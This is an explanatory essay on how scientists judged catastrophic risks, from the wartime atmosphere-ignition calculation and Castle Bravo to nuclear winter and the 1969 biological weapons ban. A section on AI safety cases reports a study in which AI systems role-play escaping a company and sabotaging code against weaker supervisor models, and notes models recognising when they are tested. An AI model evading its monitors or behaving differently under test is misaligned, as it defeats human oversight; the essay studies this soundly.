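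Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he wrote, "it is simply impossible." Ball also doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Another reason for doubt is that LA-602 contains a ratio of losses to gains but no probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could have got three in a million from such a ratio. The figure is best treated as an anecdote about how much risk Compton would accept.

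### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test took place at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The explosion had the force of 15 million tons of TNT. Ord gives the expected force as 5 million tons, while other accounts give 6 million.

The fuel was a solid compound of deuterium and lithium. Lithium has two natural forms, and the designers were counting on the rarer one, lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses easily with deuterium. More than half of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had wrongly ignored. The very fast neutrons from fusion break lithium-7 apart, producing tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium caused more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel. Designers later made lithium-7 a standard fuel.

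The explosion sucked up pulverised coral, which came down as radioactive ash. It fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik to the east, where children played in it. The American authorities took two to three days to evacuate the islanders. The fallout reached more than 230 Marshallese and 28 American servicemen at a weather station. Many of the people from Rongelap suffered burns and lost hair, and thyroid tumours appeared years later. Ash also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, with 23 men aboard. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Ord calls the episode "a minor international incident", which seems too mild for something that led to a crisis with Japan and strengthened the movement to ban nuclear tests.

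The lithium error was only one cause. The commanders also went ahead although the latest forecasts showed less favourable winds. Even a bomb of the expected size would have produced a great deal of fallout, though less than this one did.

### Does Bravo count against the ignition calculation?

Ord thinks the 1954 Bravo test gives reason to question the wartime calculation about the atmosphere. By then the Los Alamos scientists knew more about fusion, and they had spent much longer on Bravo than on the atmosphere, but they still made a major error. He argues that the chance of such an error should be below 1% before anyone relies on a calculation to protect humanity, and he doubts that the wartime team met that standard.

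The designers of Bravo, however, needed to know the size of the explosion, so leaving out one reaction made their answer wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they had deliberately exaggerated the gains. An error as large as Bravo's could have eliminated their narrowest margin, a factor of 1.6. But it would have made little difference to the amount of material needed to heat the air, which was more than a hundred million times what the Trinity bomb fissioned.

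Bravo shows that a capable team can leave a reaction out of its model without noticing, but it is weaker evidence about nitrogen itself. LA-602 acknowledges the possibility of such an omission when it mentions other kinds of burning. One failure can't establish an error rate, but there was another surprise five weeks later, when Castle Koon, a test in the same series, yielded the equivalent of about 110,000 tons of TNT instead of the million its designers had expected.

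Bethe was right about the physics, but Ord asks whether the scientists had good enough grounds for their confidence at the time. He fairly objects that secrecy prevented outside review, and that the people checking whether the bomb was safe to test wanted it for their country. He suggests that a second group should have worked on the problem independently, while a "red team" made the best case for stopping.

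### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report can supply only this figure, because its authors have to assume that their own argument works. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the argument does not work.

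Suppose that the chance of igniting the atmosphere is three in a million if the argument is sound, that there is a 1% chance of a flaw, and that a flawed argument leaves a 1% chance of disaster. The total is

0.000003 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000103

This is about 1 in 10,000, or 34 times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term. These numbers are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on them:

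| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total risk, per million | Multiple of the stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1,003 | 334 |
| 1% | 1% | 103 | 34 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 13 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 4 | 1.3 |

There is some evidence for the first column. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. They treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The second column is mostly guesswork. If ignition would still be nearly impossible despite a flaw in the nitrogen calculation, as Bethe would surely have said, the correction is close to zero.

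The formula also applies to a claim that a disaster is impossible. Such a claim sets P(X|A) to zero but doesn't change the second term, which covers the case where the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues say that doubt about an argument is more likely to raise a near-zero risk estimate than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher.

They also consider the objection that no argument can be perfectly safe, so the formula would forbid everything. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the danger of relying on the first. LA-602 described two main obstacles to ignition, the loss of energy and the difficulty of heating enough air. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of being flawed, and disaster had a 1% chance if both were, the second term would fall from 100 in a million to one in a million. The real improvement would be smaller, since the same people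 made both arguments using much of the same physics.

Particle physics provides an example of a flawed safety argument. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York operated for five years under a safety report that relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and still found the risk extremely small.

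### The Compton constant

Twenty years later Tegmark helped apply the idea of a calculated risk limit to AI. With Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, he coined the term "Compton constant" for the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They wanted a number like those regulators use in other fields, such as the American limit for nuclear reactors, under which core damage must occur less than once in 10,000 years.

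Engels and colleagues study a plan in which weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. They turn it into a contest between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to get round it. Each model gets a rating like a chess player's, and the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard at that game. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Houdini 400 points ahead leaves the Guard with 9%. The researchers had language models play four games and measured how each side's rating rose with the general ability of the model. They then calculated what would happen if a Guard supervised a slightly stronger model, which became the Guard for the next one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three steps with a 90% chance each would give 73%.

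For a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the estimated chances of success were:

- 51.7% in a debate before a judge
- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor
- 10.0% in detecting sabotaged computer code
- 9.4% in a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from a company

The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The other results don't mean that a real AI system would escape nine times out of ten, because the researchers told the models to deceive, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. The researchers give no value for the Compton constant and present the method as a first step, to be repeated in more realistic settings.

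They also point out that a small risk adds up if it recurs. If the chance of losing control were 1% each month, the chance of still having control would fall to one half in just under six years.

The available estimates of the risk from AI are still opinions. Engels and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–20% and note that Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, considers the risk negligible. Even 10% is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. When the estimated risk is that high, a possible flaw in the argument hardly changes the total, so the formula matters most when a developer claims that the risk is tiny.

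### Safety cases for AI

Such a claim would need a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed working towards them for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company recommended isolated test environments, tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and monitors that can pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new levels of ability bring new complexity.

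OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It also says that OpenAI used teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment. This resembles the red team that Ord says should have been used in 1945, but OpenAI runs the exercise itself. The internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

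*Control* techniques are meant to keep an AI system safe even if it tries to evade its supervisors. A month earlier, outside researchers had reported in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that nobody had yet demonstrated a safety case showing that these techniques were sufficient for a powerful system that might be untrustworthy. They had also found no documented case of a leading company using protocols for supervising AI more capable than its overseers in its production work.

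On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, and the proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced.

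In 1945, Bethe and Konopinski could use well-tested laws of energy and electrical repulsion to predict what nitrogen would do at temperatures nobody had produced. AI researchers have no comparable theory to predict what a model will be able to do, or try to do, after further training. Better measurements would help, but they wouldn't supply such a theory. A safety case need not start from fundamental laws, since aviation and nuclear power also depend on testing and operating experience. But engineers in those industries can study many failures of parts and systems, while there are no recorded cases of advanced AI permanently escaping control that could be used to calculate a rate.

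AI developers can still deliberately overestimate the danger, as Konopinski and his colleagues did. AI control researchers already do this when they assume that a model is hostile and test whether their safeguards hold. However, it is hard to decide how capable they should assume the model is. The physicists could base their worst case on the size of a nitrogen nucleus, but nobody knows of a similar limit on how good an AI system could become at evading its supervisors.

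## Which effects of nuclear weapons were discovered too late?

Nuclear weapons had existed for 37 years before anyone calculated how much the smoke from the fires they start could darken the sky. Physicists took 17 years to learn, by accident, how much electrical damage a bomb exploded in space could do. Government scientists did know early about the dangers of fallout and strontium-90, but the public learned of them late.

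### Fallout from the first test

In 1940, Frisch and Peierls predicted that a nuclear bomb would produce dangerous fallout. Shortly before the Trinity test, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that radioactive dust might fall on people living nearby. Hirschfelder later recalled that few colleagues believed them, but that nobody dared to ignore the possibility. The army sent out monitoring teams and prepared to evacuate residents, but it did not warn or evacuate anyone. After the test, it announced that an ammunition store had blown up.

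Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that potentially very dangerous dust had fallen in a band stretching about 90 miles to the north-east. He advised holding any similar test at a site where nobody lived within at least 150 miles. In 1951 the US government began testing in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model* lists an early Los Alamos report, marked "secret", on contamination throughout New Mexico.

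The army did not look for fallout from the Trinity test much beyond New Mexico, and Kodak found the more distant fallout. In 1945 the company's customers complained of fogged X-ray film. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced the damage to radioactive cardboard from mills in Indiana and Iowa, roughly 1,000 miles from the test, and published his findings in 1949.

In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (2026), Philippe, Alzner and colleagues estimate where the rest of the dust went. They combined government records of 94 explosions with hourly reconstructions of the weather and a model of how particles drift and settle. They calculate that Trinity's fallout reached every contiguous state except Washington and Oregon within ten days. To check the method, they compared its results with National Cancer Institute estimates for later tests in Nevada. For bombs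 exploded on towers, as Trinity was, 97% of their county figures were within a factor of ten of the institute's, but only 59% were within a factor of two. Their results are therefore better evidence of where fallout landed than of how much landed in any one county.

The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the Trinity test may have caused several hundred cancers in New Mexico, though the estimate is highly uncertain. Congress began compensating people downwind of the Nevada test site in 1990 but did not include those downwind of Trinity until July 2025, 80 years after the test.

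### Strontium-90 in bones and teeth

Strontium-90, a product of fission, loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. It is chemically similar to calcium, so it collects in bone. Biologists knew this by the early 1940s, and in 1943 Oppenheimer and Fermi discussed using radioactive strontium to poison an enemy's food. When bomb tests later scattered strontium-90 around the world, rain carried it down onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Nobody had measured beforehand how much would reach people.

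In 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, began a secret investigation called Project Sunshine. Its scientists collected human bones from many countries, including those of stillborn babies, often without asking the families. In 1957 a Columbia University team working for the project published a worldwide survey showing strontium-90 in people of all ages. Concentrations were highest in young children, whose bones were still growing.

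The next year the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed collecting milk teeth, which children lose anyway. A tooth takes up strontium while it is forming, around the time of birth, and keeps most of it, so teeth sorted by year of birth record past exposure. A citizens' group in St. Louis, working with local scientists, collected about 300,000 teeth. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published its first results in 1961, sixteen years after Trinity. Later results showed about 50 times as much strontium-90 in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950.

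*Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* describes a similar programme in Switzerland. The programme's measurements start with children born in 1950, but budget cuts left a gap for those born between 1972 and 1980, and it restarted only after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. All these surveys measured exposure, not illness. The dose to each child was small, and nobody has a reliable count of the cancers that strontium-90 caused.

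### The pulse from Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962, in the Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a bomb with the force of 1.4 million tons of TNT about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Honolulu, some 1,450 kilometres away, about 300 streetlights went out and burglar alarms rang. The cause was an electromagnetic pulse, a very brief burst of radio energy that drives currents through wires.

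Physicists had expected some pulse. Fermi anticipated an electrical signal at Trinity, and the team shielded its equipment. Instruments also picked up a pulse from a high-altitude test in 1958, but nobody understood it well enough to predict what Starfish Prime would do. Its pulse went off the scale of many instruments.

Conrad Longmire of Los Alamos worked out the explanation the following year. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules 20 to 40 kilometres up. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and because they turn almost together, they give off one powerful pulse. The pulse reaches everywhere on the ground with a line of sight to the explosion, which for a bomb exploded 400 kilometres up means anywhere within about 2,200 kilometres.

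The explosion also left a belt of fast electrons around the Earth, which lasted for years and helped to disable at least seven satellites. One was Telstar 1, which was launched the day after the test and relayed the first live television across the Atlantic. The danger grew partly because technology changed. In 1945 there were no satellites to damage, and the valves then used in electronic equipment withstood electromagnetic pulses better than the transistors that replaced them.

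### How burning cities could cause a nuclear winter

The heat of a nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and electrical equipment. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a strong rising column of hot air carries up smoke containing black carbon, or soot. Rain removes most smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so some of the soot can rise into the stratosphere, above the weather, and remain there for years.

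Less sunlight then reaches the ground. The fraction of direct sunlight that gets through from overhead is

e^(−τ)

where τ, the optical depth, measures how much the smoke blocks. An optical depth of 0.5 lets through 61% of direct sunlight, 1 lets through 37%, and 5 less than 1%. Land cools within days or weeks and rainfall drops, because less water evaporates. A summer frost can destroy a harvest, and even a cooling of a few degrees shortens the growing season. Countries far from the war could go hungry, especially if exporters kept their grain at home.

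Two studies in the mid-1960s came close to the idea of nuclear winter. The Physics Today article *nuclear winter a matter of degrees* traces loose mentions of smoke and climate to a 1965 Hudson Institute report and a 1966 RAND report, but finds no calculation before 1982. A 1975 National Academy of Sciences report concentrated on dust and the ozone layer. According to the American Institute of Physics' history of climate research, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen read that report after sampling smoke from forest burning in Brazil, and worried that it had not fully accounted for smoke.

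In 1982, Crutzen and John Birks estimated that forest fires after a major war could put 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half the Northern Hemisphere and cut noon sunlight in summer by a factor of between 2 and 150. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues added burning cities and calculated the cooling. In their main case, a war with weapons equivalent to 5 billion tons of TNT, temperatures in the continental interiors fell to about −23 °C. By then the world had tens of thousands of warheads, and the total peaked at over 70,000 later in the decade, according to *Extinction of the human species*.

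### The dispute over soot

Critics attacked the 1983 model because it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or the warmth of the oceans. Three-dimensional models then gave milder results, and some climate scientists began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Others questioned the fires. The National Academies noted a 1985 study that found 10 to 100 times less fuel around rural targets than earlier authors had assumed. Teller stressed the uncertainty and called Sagan a "propagandizer", as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

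Sagan overreached in 1991 when he warned that burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt harvests in South Asia. The smoke mostly stayed low and the cooling was local. But in 2017 sunlight lifted Canadian forest fire smoke from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months. The lifting mechanism is therefore real, but it is unclear how much soot a burning city would send high enough for this lifting to matter.

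The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, summarises the main estimates:

| Study | War assumed | Smoke or soot, million tonnes | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crutzen and Birks, 1982 | 5,750 million tons of TNT | 200–400 | No figure |
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | 5,000 million tons | 225 | About 35 °C in continental interiors, before allowing for the oceans |
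| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 million tons | 180 | 10–20 °C |
| Toon, Robock and colleagues, 2007 | 100 bombs of 15,000 tons | 5 (soot only) | 1.25 °C, global average |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | A similar regional war | 0.20–0.24 (soot above 12 km) | Not statistically significant |

The teams in the last two rows differ by a factor of more than 20 on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, but they broadly agree on what 5 million tonnes would do there. Reisner's team, at Los Alamos, also modelled that amount and found a maximum cooling of about 2 °C. Toon's team assumed 11 tonnes of burnable material for every person in the target area, while Reisner's used the fuel in a generic American suburb, which is probably a poor guide to the centre of Karachi or Mumbai.

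Ross argues that the dispute follows institutional interests, with university scientists finding severe effects and the weapons laboratories casting doubt on them. That is broadly true, but a study from one of the weapons laboratories is an important exception. In August 1983, four months before Turco's paper appeared, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* presented preliminary findings, marked as not for outside distribution. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, quotes its statement that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature".

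The newest work has not settled the question of soot. According to Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, a University of Exeter study found that a nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia would cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1 °C in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5 °C. The study assumed 5 million tonnes of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation (2026)* relies on existing simulations that assume either 5 or 150 million tonnes. *COMBUST (2025)* is more relevant to the dispute because it maps the fuel itself, the combustible mass of buildings, though only in the contiguous United States.

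The National Academies concluded that the first and last steps in the chain, the fires and how people would respond, are the most uncertain, so estimates of deaths vary. Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Their 2 billion figure assumes a much larger regional war than the one in the table, with about 47 million tonnes of soot. Ord thinks human extinction is a real possibility, while *Extinction of the human species* considers it unlikely as a direct result of nuclear war. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report in 2027, in the organisation's first broad study of the subject since 1988.

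### Why did it take so long?

None of the three common explanations for such delays fits all four cases. Historians and scientists commonly say that nobody had the job of looking for the effect, that the data were secret, or that the effect lay outside the weapons builders' field.

| Effect | Did anyone have the job of looking? | Did secrecy cause the delay? | Was it outside the builders' field? |
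|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity fallout | Yes near the site, no farther away | Yes, for the public | Partly |
| Strontium-90 | Yes, well before the tooth survey | Yes, for the public | Yes, but the government hired biologists |
| Starfish Prime pulse | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear winter | Not until 1983 | Hardly | Yes |

Nuclear winter is the clearest case of an effect that nobody was responsible for studying. The Pentagon studied what it called prompt effects, such as blast and local fallout, because these determined whether an attack would destroy its target. It did not ask the National Research Council to assess the atmospheric effects until early 1983, after Crutzen and Birks had published. Secrecy explains little of the delay, since information about smoke from forest fires and the wartime firestorms in Hamburg and Tokyo was public. The people who connected these facts had studied smoke, volcanoes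 and dust storms on Mars.

Secrecy matters most for fallout and strontium-90, but it delayed the public's knowledge more than the government's. The army had Warren's report on the Trinity test within a week. The ranchers downwind were not told what the army knew, so they could not act on it, and outside scientists could not check the official reassurances.

None of these explanations fits Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse was a physics problem, and the physicists studying it had access to the secret data, but they had the wrong theory for explosions at that height. A smaller test with better instruments would probably have helped, but a new office or a wider range of specialists might not have.

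### How well have experts forecast AI?

Most published AI forecasts are about what AI will be able to do rather than the effects it will have, so they are only partly comparable to these cases. Experts have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated AI's capabilities.

Many people have underestimated how quickly AI would pass difficult tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The same month, the institute published a survey in which the typical expert did not expect AI to match a team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving until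 after 2030, although a model released that April had already done so.

Other forecasts predicted change too early, especially in everyday work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ and train them. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, in May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own software, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). That is still a remarkable change, but Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers. These examples are prominent rather than representative, but they suggest that experts can underestimate both AI's test scores and the time it takes to change how people work.

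Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date, if it arrives this century, of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median in July 2026 was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's definition requires AI to be better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus uses a list of specific tests, though its stricter question also requires some physical skill. The institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

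### Can evaluators still measure the newest models?

METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by the length of task they can complete half the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, though METR later corrected some recent values downwards by up to 20%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only "at least 16 hours", because its tasks, like many of the instruments at Starfish Prime, did not cover a large enough range. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

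Mathematics tests have become too easy for the best models in much the same way. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared that tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A score that high can't show whether a model can only just solve the problems or could solve much harder ones.

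Results also depend on the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores from the same day on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The standard software allows a fairer comparison between companies, but the higher score is closer to what a determined user could achieve with the model. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

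Unlike the weapons laboratories before 1983, AI companies and some governments already pay people to look for dangerous effects. But those people mostly test for dangers that someone has already thought of, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. The Pentagon's specialists in blast and fallout were also good at measuring what they had been asked to measure. AI evaluators have the added difficulty that their findings can quickly go out of date. Longmire's explanation of the pulse still holds for any bomb exploded at that height, whereas a careful study of one AI model may reveal little about the model that replaces it a few months later.

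## Why were biological weapons renounced, and why did the ban not hold?

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since 1943. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme any country is known to have had.

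### The American programme

The US Army opened its laboratory at Camp Detrick, Maryland, during the Second World War, when American officials feared that Germany or Japan might use germs first. By the late 1960s the programme had a test range in Utah and a factory in Arkansas, and the army had made weapons from seven germs and toxins (poisons made by living things). Some were meant to kill and others to make soldiers too ill to fight. The army also staged about 200 mock attacks around the country, including one in the New York subway, using substitutes for the real germs. In 1968 it tested real weapons in the Pacific on caged animals aboard ships.

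The molecular biologist Matthew Meselson told PBS's *Plague War* that published accounts judged the Pacific tests very successful. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes a programme that had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" just as Nixon ended it. Nixon was therefore giving up weapons that worked, which makes his decision more surprising than cancelling a failed project would have been.

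### What the 1969 review weighed

Public anger prompted the review. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1967 Meselson helped write a letter urging President Johnson to review the country's policy on chemical and biological weapons, and about 5,000 scientists signed it. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Dugway test range in Utah after an aircraft sprayed nerve agent there. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, expected the criticism to grow, and on 30 April 1969 he asked for a full study of chemical and biological weapons.

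The public was mostly angry about chemical weapons such as nerve agent, tear gas and herbicides, but officials and journalists commonly treated chemical and biological warfare as one thing, "CBW". Laird wanted to separate them, and the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which records Nixon's orders, begins by abolishing the joint term. Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely but kept chemical ones, promising only not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first. The army therefore kept its nerve agent, which had caused the scandal in Utah.

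Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered the study on 28 May. Over the next six months officials from the Defense and State Departments, the CIA and other agencies examined what the weapons were for, what rivals had and how allies would react. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects many of their papers. Laird came to favour keeping only defensive research, and State Department officials advised their secretary to support him. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told Kissinger in October that a panel of scientists had recommended destroying the stocks.

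The military case against biological weapons was that the United States did not need them. Germs are a poor choice for battle because their spread depends on the weather and they take days to make people ill, while a battle may be over in hours. The United States already had nuclear weapons for retaliation against a whole country. Meselson calls the stronger claim, that the government thought biological weapons did not work, a "myth", though a useful one because it discourages other countries from making such weapons.

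Another reason for officials to stop was proliferation, the spread of weapons to more countries. Biological weapons cost far less than nuclear ones, and American research was showing how to make them. By continuing, the United States would be developing a way for much poorer states to threaten it. Meselson, who read most of the papers submitted to Nixon, recalls that this was one of their main security arguments.

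Nixon also saw a political advantage in the decision. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it, and he remarked that it gave liberals "something to think about". It is hard to say which reason mattered most to him, because neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

### Matthew Meselson's part

Meselson was already well known for an experiment showing how DNA copies itself when he took a summer job at the US arms control agency in 1963. His superiors assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about the subject and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he describes touring Fort Detrick, as the camp was by then called, and asking an officer why one building was making anthrax. The officer said it would be cheaper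 than nuclear weapons. Meselson decided that the low cost was the best reason to stop. He compared a cheap weapon of this kind to a hydrogen bomb that anybody could buy for a dollar, and thought a rich country with a nuclear arsenal should want the most destructive weapons to stay expensive.

For several years few people in government took much interest. But Meselson had become friends with Kissinger at Harvard, and after Nixon's election the two met by chance at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed to the president.

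The papers from 1969 suggest that others besides Matthew Meselson helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention. Laird asked for the review, DuBridge's panel reached the same conclusion as Meselson, and the British had already drafted a treaty. Meselson gave a good argument to people who were ready to hear it. Ashton Carter, a former defence secretary, has said that Meselson is more responsible for the convention than anyone else in the world, according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018), but Carter was speaking at an event in Meselson's honour.

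There is better evidence of Meselson's influence on a smaller decision a few months later. The November order had not made clear whether it covered toxins, which chemists can in principle make without any living organism. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them. In a paper for the president, Kissinger set out three options and favoured the middle one, a ban only on toxins made by living things. Meselson had written a paper arguing for a complete ban, in which he quoted a *Washington Post* editorial's question about how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". In February 1970 Nixon chose the complete ban. Kissinger later told Meselson that the passage about the president's credibility was the only part that mattered.

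The 1969 decision is a case in which people foresaw a consequence and acted on it. Like James Franck and his colleagues in 1945, Meselson warned that other countries would learn from American weapons how to make their own. But Franck's group was asking a government at war to hold back a weapon that it hoped would end the war. Meselson was writing to a friend who ran the review, and the defence secretary was willing to give up the weapons in question.

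Even this decision was not fully carried out. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had defied Nixon's order by keeping a small store of germs and toxins, enough to sicken or kill a very large number of people. For five years the rest of the government had not noticed the violation.

### What the convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It now has 189 members. It bans germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and equipment designed to use them as weapons. Members must destroy any they have and must not help anyone else get them. Because the treaty has no list of germs, it covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972.

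The treaty has no inspectorate, so a member that suspects another of cheating can only ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action. The treaty lacked inspections for several reasons. The British government, which wrote the first draft, thought reliable checks were technically impossible because a factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. According to James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, some early proposals even considered restrictions on breweries. The Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and believed it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so it had less reason to insist on inspections.

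The political scientist Tristan Volpe gives a more general explanation in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues. He finds that arms control is hardest to verify when a technology is widely used in civilian life and its military uses look much like its civilian ones. Inspectors then have to see a great deal of legitimate work to find the weapons, and the inspected country has good reasons not to show them that work. Volpe calls this combination a "dead zone" for verifiable agreements, and biotechnology falls into it.

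### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that held the official copies of the treaty, but from about 1973 it expanded its biological weapons work through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled enormous quantities of germs, some of them prepared for delivery by intercontinental missile.

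Western governments had suspicions but few details until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, left for the United States in 1992. Russia admitted the programme that year in a declaration to the other members of the convention, though it described the main production plants as standby facilities. Meselson points out that the convention bans making the weapons but not building a factory that could make them. This loophole would not excuse the stockpiles the defectors described. The programme's existence is well established, but the largest figures for its output depend more heavily on what former insiders said.

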